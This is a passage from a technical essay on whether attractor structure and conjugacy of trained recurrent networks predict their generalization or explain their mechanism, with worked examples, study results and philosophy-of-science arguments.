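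If only one network of a pair has a limit cycle, the two are not orbitally equivalent. A list of attractors would show this difference if the search covered cycles as well as fixed points. The list would not show where a Set pulse sends the state, or whether the path after Ready passes through a Go pulse before coming to rest. Two networks could share a single resting state and still differ in both respects.

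### A graph that includes inputs and outputs

To capture such differences, Turner and colleagues reduce each network to a graph. Their algorithm

1. runs the network without input and records the trajectory,
2. injects the task's inputs at suitable points along it,
3. follows each new trajectory until it repeats or becomes very slow,
4. merges trajectories where the distance between them is small compared with their speed, and
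5. removes redundant nodes with a set of local rules.

Each remaining node stands for a region of states that have the same output and the same past and future under the task's inputs. Some arrows represent motion without input, and others represent the effect of a particular pulse. The connection graph used to compare fixed points has only the first kind of arrow.

Most of the 400 networks trained on each task produced one of a few types of graph. Four types covered 93% of the networks for interval reproduction and 88% for interval discrimination, while eight types covered 69% for delayed discrimination. Architecture affected which types appeared. The most common type among GRUs trained on interval reproduction did not occur in any of the 400 simple networks.

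Turner and colleagues also tested whether activity on training trials could predict a network's graph type. They measured features such as the curvature and speed of trajectories and the similarity between the paths in different parts of a trial. A classifier trained on 90% of the networks predicted the types of the rest with above-chance accuracy over 50 repetitions. For interval discrimination, it distinguished networks with limit cycles from those without. For interval reproduction, it confused the two most common types, whose dynamics are similar during the trained intervals and differ only after the Go pulse. Activity on training trials therefore contains some information about how a network generalizes, but it does not always reveal differences that appear later.

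The graph discards durations, so it cannot show whether a network reproduces an interval accurately. The algorithm also uses only input sequences that fit the task, such as one Ready and one Set pulse per trial, so two networks with the same graph could still respond differently to a second Ready pulse.

### One line attractor, different errors

All the networks that Turner and colleagues trained on context-dependent integration formed an approximate line attractor, which makes it harder to predict from attractors how these networks will generalize. They tested the networks on five new input patterns that each summed to zero, so the correct final output was zero. The errors on these patterns varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error. These errors correlated only weakly with measurements of the linearized dynamics, including the length of the selection vector and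 the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. Longer training reduced the variation but did not remove it.

The trained networks differed in the size of their errors, not in their kind of behaviour. An approximate line attractor allows such differences. For example, if a network receives a pulse of 1 and, 20 steps later, a pulse of −1, the final total is about −0.02 when its slow mode retains 99.9% of its value per step. When the mode retains 99%, the total is about −0.18, nine times as far from zero. Both modes are slow, and the two one-variable systems are topologically conjugate. Nobody tested the trained networks for conjugacy, so the results show only that networks with the same kind of attractor can generalize differently.

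### Similar dynamics and the spread of errors

Ann Huang and colleagues at the Kempner Institute measured similarity and generalization on a much larger scale. They trained 3,400 networks on flip-flop memory, delayed discrimination, sine-wave generation and path integration (tracking a position from movements), with 50 networks in each condition. They measured how much the dynamics differed by averaging the DSA distance between networks on training trials. To measure generalization, they doubled the length of the delay in delayed discrimination and of the whole trial in the other tasks, then calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

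| What the researchers increased | Difference in dynamics | Spread of errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fell | Fell |
| Network size | Fell | Fell |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Fell | Fell |
| Feature learning | Fell | Rose |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal responses rather than using the random responses it started with. More feature learning made the networks' dynamics on training trials more similar, but their errors on longer trials more varied. In three of the tasks, it also raised the average error on longer trials, and the researchers suggest that the networks had overfitted the training trials.

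This is good evidence that similarity in training does not guarantee similar generalization, but it does not show that equivalent networks generalize differently. The DSA distance between two halves of one network's activity was on average about a tenth of the distance between networks, so the networks' dynamics still differed measurably. The spread of errors is also a coarse measure, because two networks can make equally large errors in opposite directions and add nothing to it.

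Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for networks that differ as much as possible. They trained a standard network and then a second one, with a penalty if a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the second's. They then trained a third network to differ from both. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that the readout uses, because this part must match if all the networks perform the task.

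On the three-bit flip-flop, one of these alternative networks had no stable fixed point at any of the eight memories. The other had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but all eight were unstable. Both relied on oscillations and made slight output errors. Despite the large differences in fixed points, most models performed almost identically when Qian and Pehlevan tested them with new noise levels and trial lengths. One alternative did moderately better than the standard networks under strong noise.

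The difference between networks mattered more in a task that required holding an angle in memory. One alternative network outperformed the standard ones when noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but did worse when the memory period was short. Standard networks usually performed better under the trained conditions. Qian and Pehlevan produced only two alternatives per task, so their results show that such differences can occur, but not how often.

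### States that training never visits

One reason for the mismatch is that fixed-point searches start from states visited during the task. Compare two one-unit memories, constructed for illustration:

dx/dt = x − x³

dx/dt = (x − x³)(16 − x²)(25 − x²)/400

Both systems have stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable point at 0. The second also has unstable points at ±4 and stable points at ±5. Each pulse instantly changes x by +1.8 or −1.8, and the output is the sign of x.

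If training leaves enough time between pulses for the state to settle, x stays between −2.8 and 2.8, and both memories always store the sign of the last pulse. A search that follows decreasing q from these states finds only −1, 0 and 1 in either system.

The two memories can give different outputs when the pulses differ from those in training only in their timing. If both memories start at x = 1 and receive two positive pulses in immediate succession, the state of each jumps to 4.6. The three-point memory then returns to 1, while the seven-point memory moves on to 5. Their outputs still agree. When a negative pulse arrives later, the three-point memory goes from 1 to −0.8 and settles correctly at −1. The seven-point memory goes from 5 to 3.2 and settles at 1, so its output has the wrong sign.

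Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, prove a general result of this kind for systems with several attractors, where the recordings used to fit a model cover only some of the basins of attraction. If the model class includes every continuously differentiable velocity function, then under mild conditions infinitely many models have zero error in the recorded basins but an error above some fixed size in the others. More data from the recorded basins cannot rule these models out.

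They tested three common types of model on the Duffing oscillator, with parameters that give it two basins. They trained each type 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but failed in the other. The same architectures could reproduce both basins when trained on both, so the failure did not come from a lack of capacity.

Starting from a correct model did not solve the problem. Göring and colleagues took 20 models that were accurate in both basins and continued training them on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed.

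The result has an exception when the researcher already knows which terms can appear in the equations. A single trajectory is then usually enough to determine the system everywhere, unless the trajectory itself satisfies an algebraic equation. For example, adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the equations does not change a trajectory on the circle x² + y² = 1, so the researcher cannot tell from that trajectory whether such a term is present.

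The theorem does not apply exactly to tanh networks, because their velocity functions are analytic, and two analytic functions that agree exactly throughout one basin must agree everywhere. But training makes the functions agree only approximately, so they can still differ elsewhere, as in the two memories above. The models in these experiments had no task inputs. In a network that has them, an unfamiliar input can move the state into a basin that training left unconstrained.

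### Inputs that keep changing

A fixed-point search also holds the input constant, which matters when a task's input varies continuously. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to move along a track and stop at a reward zone. On half of the trials the zone had no cue, so a network had to compute its location from its speed. A line attractor held the location while the network was stopped, but during movement the dynamics had a single stable point ahead of the current location.

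When Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for one step, the network's estimate of its location went wrong and then recovered on the next step. They traced this correction to many weak components of the recurrent weight matrix. A version of the network with only the five strongest components kept much of the location signal and earned over 75% of the rewards at trained speeds. At new speeds, a reduced network needed more than 128 components to stop as accurately as the full one. The five-component network was already less accurate at trained speeds, and they did not establish that its fixed points matched the original's, so this is not a clear example of equal dynamics. The results do show that the full network relied on a response to changing input that its main low-dimensional pattern of activity does not explain.

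A small example isolates the problem. Suppose that the input, A or B, selects the matrix that updates a two-unit network:

M_A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and M_B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

A second network uses M_A for both inputs. Under either constant input, both networks have one stable fixed point at zero, with both eigenvalues equal to 0.5. They are also linearly equivalent under each input, because swapping the two units turns M_B into M_A. But if the input alternates between A and B, activity grows about 4.5-fold every two steps in the first network and decays in the second. The networks fail the stricter condition that one relabelling must work for all inputs, because the relabelling that works for A does not work for B.

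### What a complete phase portrait would require

Complete phase portraits, showing how the state moves from every point under every input, would avoid all these failures. If we also knew the starting state and the readout, we could predict the response to any input sequence by applying the update rule one step at a time. But the portraits for different inputs would have to share one set of coordinates and include speeds and transient paths. They would then contain the same information as the network's equations, which is far more than a list of attractors contains.

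Some predictions are hard even when the equations are known. The three-bit flip-flop has 27 possible inputs per step, so there are about 200 trillion possible input sequences of ten steps. Turner and colleagues considered following every input from every state but rejected the idea because the number of trajectories can grow exponentially.

This enumeration is unnecessary if the state space divides into finitely many regions, where each region has a single output and each input sends all the states in a region to the same next region. A table of these transitions then covers sequences of any length. With well-separated pulses, an ideal three-bit memory needs eight regions and 8 × 27 = 216 transitions. Each transition must hold for every state in its region, and showing this is much harder than following one trajectory.

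The output of the seven-point memory is positive whenever x is above zero, but those states have to be split into more than one region, because a negative pulse leads to −1 from x = 1 and to 1 from x = 5. The graphs of Turner and colleagues are estimates of such a table from a sample of trajectories, and they would not show this split if no trajectory in the sample reached the basin around 5.

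## Are invariant descriptions too coarse to explain a mechanism?

A list of attractors is useful because it is much shorter than the equations it summarizes. Some researchers go further and treat it as the network's mechanism. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao, in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, compared networks trained by different learning rules and concluded that "RNN attractor topologies, and therefore dynamical mechanisms, are similar". One can object to the step from topology to mechanism as follows:

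1. A mechanistic explanation must distinguish systems that produce their outputs by different causal routes.
2. Fixed-point structure and conjugacy class do not distinguish such systems.
3. Therefore, fixed-point structure and conjugacy class are not mechanistic explanations.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because a fact can be part of a mechanistic explanation without being the whole explanation.

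### Similar fixed points in thousands of networks

The best-known evidence for invariants comes from Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who trained networks on the three-bit flip-flop, sine-wave generation and context-dependent integration. They used four architectures (a plain recurrent network, the GRU, the LSTM and a simpler gated design called the UGRNN), two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 random starts for each combination, they trained 2,880 networks per task.

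They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by reducing it to its main components and measuring how well a linear map could align two networks. On this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. In one comparison, a trained tanh network resembled an untrained ReLU network more than it resembled a trained ReLU network. A high similarity score therefore did not show that two networks could do the same task.

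The fixed points varied much less. In the flip-flop task, all the architectures had very similar tables of transitions between fixed points, based on 100 starts near each point. In sine-wave generation, every network had one fixed point for each input frequency. In context-dependent integration, all the architectures formed approximate line attractors.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the fixed points, the transitions between them, the limit cycles and the linearized dynamics a "computational scaffold", which they say often appears universal. They compare this to universality in physics, where the same numbers, called critical exponents, describe materials as different as water and magnets near certain phase transitions. Physicists can calculate these numbers from the simplest model in the class. If networks also fall into such classes, a researcher could study the simplest network in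 each one and expect to find the same scaffold in a brain circuit that solves the same task.

The results need some qualifications. The line attractors did cluster by activation function, and the gated networks integrated evidence with many slow modes, while the plain networks used one. The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers kept those with the most common number and discarded the rest, less than 10% of the total. When searching for fixed points, they also set every time-varying input to zero, including the flip-flop pulses and the evidence in context-dependent integration. The scaffold therefore describes the dynamics between pulses but not the effect of a pulse.

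McMahan and colleagues extended the comparison to four learning rules, using 1,920 networks of 50 units each. The rules were gradient descent, a genetic algorithm that copies and randomly alters the best networks, a rule based on correlated activity, and a method that imitates a second network. When they grouped the networks by learning rule, the silhouette score for attractor topology was close to zero. They then raised the number of contexts in the integration task from two to six, a version that only gradient descent and the genetic algorithm could handle. The score for the geometry of the activity rose from 0.10 to 0.44, while the score for topology stayed near zero.

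A silhouette score near zero means that the learning rule does not predict the topology. The networks could still have different topologies, if these vary as much within each learning-rule group as between groups.

### Whether the task leaves any choice

Two NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the tasks themselves produced the agreement. One thought that each task might have only one possible solution strategy, which would make the result "somewhat trivial". The other pointed out that if there is always one fixed point per condition, every network will probably have the same topology, whatever it has learned. This reviewer also said that the key feature of the sine-wave task is the limit cycle, not the fixed point.

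For sine-wave generation, a short calculation supports the second reviewer. In a tanh network with a constant input u, the fixed points are the solutions of

x = W tanh(x) + Bu.

The right-hand side is continuous and bounded, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point for any weights. An untrained network with weak recurrent weights has exactly one, so finding one fixed point per input is not evidence that a network has learned to oscillate. The eigenvalues are better evidence, since the fixed points of the trained networks had a growing mode with a frequency close to the target, while that untrained network has only decaying modes.

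In their reply, the researchers confirmed they had always found a single fixed point for each input in this task. They acknowledged that their method requires equal numbers of fixed points, which they describe as the method's major limitation in the published discussion. They also agreed to explain further why they chose these tasks, in terms of the basic computations each one exposes.

Later experiments show more directly that other solutions exist. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard networks on context-dependent integration, with ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales, and all of them learned line attractors. When they penalized networks for resembling a standard one, the networks learned to integrate with oscillations instead. These networks had unstable fixed points but did not directly use them to store the total. The two contexts differed in the shape of their trajectories,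 whereas in a standard network they occupy different regions of state space.

The same method produced an alternative to the ring attractor in a task that required remembering an angle. The activity rotated during the delay, and the direction in state space that encoded the angle rotated with it. The network had a line of unstable fixed points and no ring. This network and the flip-flop networks that lacked stable memories show that the tasks can be solved without the standard fixed points. These alternative networks may have stable limit cycles, however, so they do not show that the tasks can be solved without any attractors.

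McMahan and colleagues found that the amount of noise in the training inputs also affected networks' attractor topology in a simple decision task, even though the required decisions were the same. The effect became smaller as the task became more complex.

The shared scaffold is therefore a product of both the task and the training. This weakens the inference from trained networks to brains, which may have reached a different solution by a different process. The genetic algorithm provides some evidence for the inference, because it uses no gradients and still produced the same topology as gradient descent. However, both methods started from similar random networks of the same architecture, and animal brains do not start this way. Pagan and colleagues' rats varied more in how they solved the context task than ordinary trained networks did.

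### Whether an explanation must distinguish causal routes

The best-known defence of the argument's first premise is *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, by the philosophers Kaplan and Craver (2011). They require that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

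One of their examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in alternation switch involuntarily to moving them in unison when the tempo rises. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

with a and b positive. Moving in unison (φ = 0) is always stable. At φ = π the slope of the right-hand side is a − 4b, so alternation is stable only while b is larger than a/4. The ratio b/a falls as the tempo rises, and the switch occurs when alternation becomes unstable. Kaplan and Craver regard this as an accurate description of the behaviour but not an explanation, because φ is not a part of the nervous system and the equation does not identify the parts that cause the switch.

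A fixed-point description of a recurrent network also lists stable states and the conditions under which they lose stability. The network's equations describe the mechanism more directly than the finger model does, because each coordinate of x is the activity of one unit. But relabelling the states mixes the units together, so a property that stays the same under every relabelling cannot show which unit does what.

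Batterman and Rice (2014) take the opposite view in *Minimal Model Explanations*, arguing that a model can explain why many systems behave alike without accurately representing any of them, provided one can show why the differences between the systems do not matter. In one of their examples, particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. No real fluid works like this, but on a large scale the particles flow like one, and physicists can show why the molecular details do not affect the large-scale flow.

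This is close to the analogy that Maheswaranathan and colleagues draw with phase transitions. However, their study surveys trained networks and does not derive which details are irrelevant, so it does not supply the demonstration that Batterman and Rice require. It also shows only that architecture has little effect on the fixed points, and networks with the same fixed points can still behave differently. In a latch, for example, input coupling does not affect the resting fixed points, but it determines which pulses change the memory.

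The persistent manifold theorem comes closer to what Batterman and Rice want, because it explains why memory networks with different numbers of fixed points can perform alike over short delays. The number of fixed points is a detail that does not matter here, so the explanation succeeds without including what a fixed-point analysis reports.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, gives a case from the study of single neurons. Some neurons can fire at an arbitrarily low rate when their input rises just above a threshold. Their ion channels differ, but near the threshold a change of variables reduces detailed models of these neurons to the same canonical model,

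dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ + (1 + cos θ)I,

where θ is the position in the firing cycle and I is proportional to the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. For positive I, the firing rate is √I/π, so a fourfold increase in I doubles the rate. Ross argues that this explains why such different neurons respond in the same way, even though θ is not a component of any of them.

Ross's example is a good reason to accept some explanations that ignore differences between mechanisms, but it does not support invariants that leave out the input. With I fixed at zero, the canonical model shows only a resting state, so nobody could use it to work out how the neuron's firing rate depends on its input.

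In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) calls the patterns that neuroscientists describe "ideal" because they depend partly on the scientists' own simplifications and purposes. Such a pattern can be useful without being a unique fact about the brain. The line attractor is a plausible example. McMahan and colleagues count a state as an attractor if it moves by less than 10⁻⁸ per step, but they accept movements of up to 1 when looking for slow points along a line attractor. The stricter limit gives isolated points and the looser one gives a line, and the better choice depends on how long the network has to remember.

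An intermediate view is that the necessary amount of detail depends on the question. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan deny that their position requires every detail. An explanation needs only the factors relevant to a particular contrast, that is, to why one thing happened and not another. Consider two questions about the latches with b = 0.3 and b = 1:

- Why does the output stay near 1 after a pulse ends, when it could have decayed to zero? The state is in the basin of a stable point at 1. The value of b is irrelevant, and the fixed points are the right answer.
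- Why did the same pulse flip one latch and not the other? The latches have the same fixed points at rest, so these cannot be the answer. The difference is in b.

On this view, the first premise is too strong, because an explanation only has to distinguish the causal routes that matter to the question being asked. Fixed points can then explain why a memory persists, but not why a network ignores an irrelevant input. The view doesn't support the unqualified claim that two networks with the same attractors have the same mechanism, since that claim covers both kinds of question.

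### What happens when the invariants include more

The second premise is true of fixed-point lists and conjugacy classes that leave out the input. Whether it is true of invariants in general depends on what one adds. The earlier examples provide a test:

| Pair of networks | What they share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Latches with b = 0.3 and b = 1 | All dynamics without input | Fixed points with the input on |
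| P and Q, with input to unit 1 and readouts from different units | All dynamics without input | One relabelling for both input and readout |
| Networks whose input selects M_A or M_B, or always M_A | Eigenvalues under each constant input | One relabelling for both inputs |
| Direct input modulation and selection-vector modulation | Eigenvalues in each context | A cue that can change during a trial |
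| Fast and slow rings with N = 4 | Topological conjugacy class | Decay rates |
| Double wells with a = 1 and a = 0.5, with input and readout rescaled to match | Eigenvalues and input-output map | Noise of a fixed size |
| A latch in one unit and a latch spread over 100 units | Distances, angles and response to independent noise | Which units carry the memory |

Adding inputs, readouts, timescales and noise to the description distinguishes every pair except the one in the last row. A description that includes inputs, readouts and timescales can still be invariant, as the products CAᵏB are in a linear network. Fewer relabellings preserve noise of a fixed size, but rotations still do, so the description does not have to refer to individual units.

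The more relabellings a description must stay the same under, the more it leaves out. A description that stays the same under every continuous relabelling cannot include distances or decay rates. For networks that meet its conditions, Albertini and Sontag's theorem allows only renumbering the units and reversing certain signs. A description that is invariant under these few changes can include the size of every weight. An invariant description therefore need not be coarse, and the second premise fails for descriptions that include enough detail.

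The last row of the table is an exception. The two networks respond differently to the loss of a unit, but no description that is invariant under rotations can distinguish them. An investigator who wants to predict the effect of a lesion needs a description of the parts, as Kaplan and Craver say. The choice between the labels "direct" and "indirect" input modulation is a related case, because it depends on the variables used to describe the network.

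The memories with three and seven fixed points do not belong in the table, because their complete lists of fixed points differ. An incomplete search for fixed points is a weakness of the method and does not show that the invariant is too coarse.

Invariant descriptions can also be too fine. The slow rings with 4 and 12 stable points are not conjugate, but they have the same maximum speed, which matters more to how well they perform over a short delay.

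### What recordings can determine

Adding inputs and readouts to the description is easy for an artificial network, because the researcher already has the equations. For a brain, or for a simplified model fitted to a network's activity, the researcher has to infer the equations, and several models may fit the data equally well.

Suppose that a fitted model describes many recorded neurons with a few hidden variables z:

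z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t+1),  y = Cz

Any invertible change of the hidden variables' coordinates changes the model's matrices but not its predictions for the recorded activity y. Fitting software picks one set of coordinates by convention, for instance by making the hidden variables uncorrelated. Two research groups with different conventions could therefore report different angles between the input vector and the line attractor from the same data. But they would agree on the eigenvalues, and on how much of an input pulse reaches the output through each mode. Invariance is an advantage in a model with hidden variables, because a property that changes with the coordinates may reflect only the convention.

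The same limitation applies to noise. If a single hidden variable has input weight b, readout weight c and noise of standard deviation σ, doubling b and σ while halving c leaves the statistics of the output unchanged. We therefore cannot infer b or σ separately from recordings of the output, but we can infer their ratio b/σ, the strength of the input relative to the noise. From this ratio we can tell how reliably a pulse stands out from the noise, even if we cannot tell how large the hidden activity is.

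Unmeasured inputs create a more serious problem. Suppose that an experimenter records the sequence 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 from a unit that obeys x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), without measuring u. Each of the following combinations reproduces the recording exactly:

| Internal dynamics | Inputs needed at successive steps |
|---|---|
| a = 0, no memory at all | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 |
| a = 0.5, a leaky memory | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
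| a = 1, a perfect memory | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

In general, replacing a by a′ and the input by u(t) + (a − a′)x(t) leaves the trajectory unchanged. Without input, the unit with a = 1 has a line of fixed points, while the other two models have only one each. If the inputs are unconstrained, we can't infer anything about the internal dynamics from one trajectory.

This ambiguity affects the context-dependent task. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys and found two mechanisms consistent with the data. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one and the inputs in the other. Both accounts are far more detailed than a list of fixed points, but the recordings don't determine which account's extra detail is correct.

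Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity by measuring the inputs, or by assuming that they are constant or simple. If they assumed constant input, they would choose a = 0.5 from the table, but this choice is only justified if the input really is constant. A better test is to push the state by a known amount and measure how much of the push remains one step later. None of it would remain if a = 0, half if a = 0.5, and all of it if a = 1.

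Repeating the same trial can also help. If the input is identical on two trials, subtracting one recording from the other cancels it, and the difference evolves according to a alone, plus any new noise. This works only if the input is the same, because variation that arrives from another brain area and persists over several steps would look like memory inside the recorded area.

Because of these difficulties, a researcher who doesn't know the inputs may have good reason to report only eigenvalues or fixed points, as long as the fit has determined at least those. Input-free invariants are still incomplete explanations, and such a report should leave open which inputs the circuit receives and how it routes them.

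### Relabellings that match too much

More flexible relabellings make it easier to match two systems, but the match may then mean very little. This problem has become clear in research on causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a neural network implements a simpler algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a widely used method that looks for an algorithm's variables in combinations of neurons.

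For example, a network may have to decide whether two pairs of items are alike in being equal or unequal, which one can write as (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). A natural algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two answers. To test whether the network stores the first answer in a given layer, a researcher

1. finds a change of coordinates for the layer's activity in which some coordinates are supposed to hold that answer,
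2. runs the network on two different inputs,
3. copies those coordinates from the second run into the first and converts the result back into neural activity, and
4. checks whether the output is now what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of correct outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The original method allows only changes of coordinates by an orthogonal matrix.

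*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the change of coordinates can be any one-to-one map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and for each output, every layer must have at least one state that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, suitably arranged in layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.

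The result is easiest to understand by thinking of the map as a lookup table. Every input produces a distinct state, so the table can assign to each state whatever value the algorithm would have computed for that input. A swap between two runs usually creates a combination that no single input produces. The table can send this combination to a state that gives the output the algorithm requires, and the assumptions guarantee that such a state exists. The table then contains the whole algorithm, and the network could be doing something quite different.

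The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps and measured their accuracy on new examples. On the equality task, the more complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. With orthogonal maps, accuracy on trained networks fell sharply in the third layer, which looked like evidence about where the network stored the answers. With the flexible maps, this drop disappeared and accuracy was almost perfect in every layer.

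They repeated the test on the Pythia language models, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The flexible maps matched randomly initialized models of every size to an algorithm for this task with perfect accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

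Even the flexible maps failed for an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from the copy. Accuracy on the equality task stayed around 50%, probably because the maps were too small, so the experiments do not show that every match is easy to learn. But random models that could not do the task still matched an algorithm on new examples, so such a match does not prove that a network uses the algorithm.

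Topological conjugacy is better protected against this problem, because the same continuous map has to work at every step and for every state. Both restrictions are necessary. If a different relabelling were allowed at each step, any two systems with invertible next-state maps F and G on the same state space would match, through

hₜ = Gᵗ F⁻ᵗ, which gives hₜ₊₁(F(x)) = G(hₜ(x)).

The map hₜ runs the first system backwards to its starting state, then runs the second system forwards for the same length of time, so it contains both computations in full.

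Continuity matters just as much, because a discontinuous map can match systems that behave in opposite ways. Let h(x) = 1/x for every x except 0, and let h(0) = 0. This maps the line one-to-one onto itself, and h(0.5x) = 2h(x), so it matches the system x → 0.5x, whose activity dies away, to x → 2x, whose activity grows without bound. Godara and colleagues present conjugacy as a precise version of "same computation", but the definition printed in their paper requires only a one-to-one correspondence between states, not continuity. Read literally, it would make these two systems equivalent. Their experiments avoid the problem by using smooth maps.

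When data are limited, even a smooth map can match networks with different dynamics. For any two equal-sized finite sets of distinct states, some smooth map with a smooth inverse carries one set onto the other, provided the states have two or more dimensions. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore perfectly align one recording from each of two networks, however different the networks are, as long as neither recording repeats a state. This problem could affect the method Godara and colleagues suggest for larger systems, which is to search for conjugacies with invertible neural networks.

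A researcher who uses such maps should fit them to some trajectories and test them on others, including ones that start in different basins and receive different inputs. The researcher should also fit the same family of maps to an untrained network, because the random language models passed a test on new examples. If the untrained network matches just as well, the match is not evidence of a shared computation.
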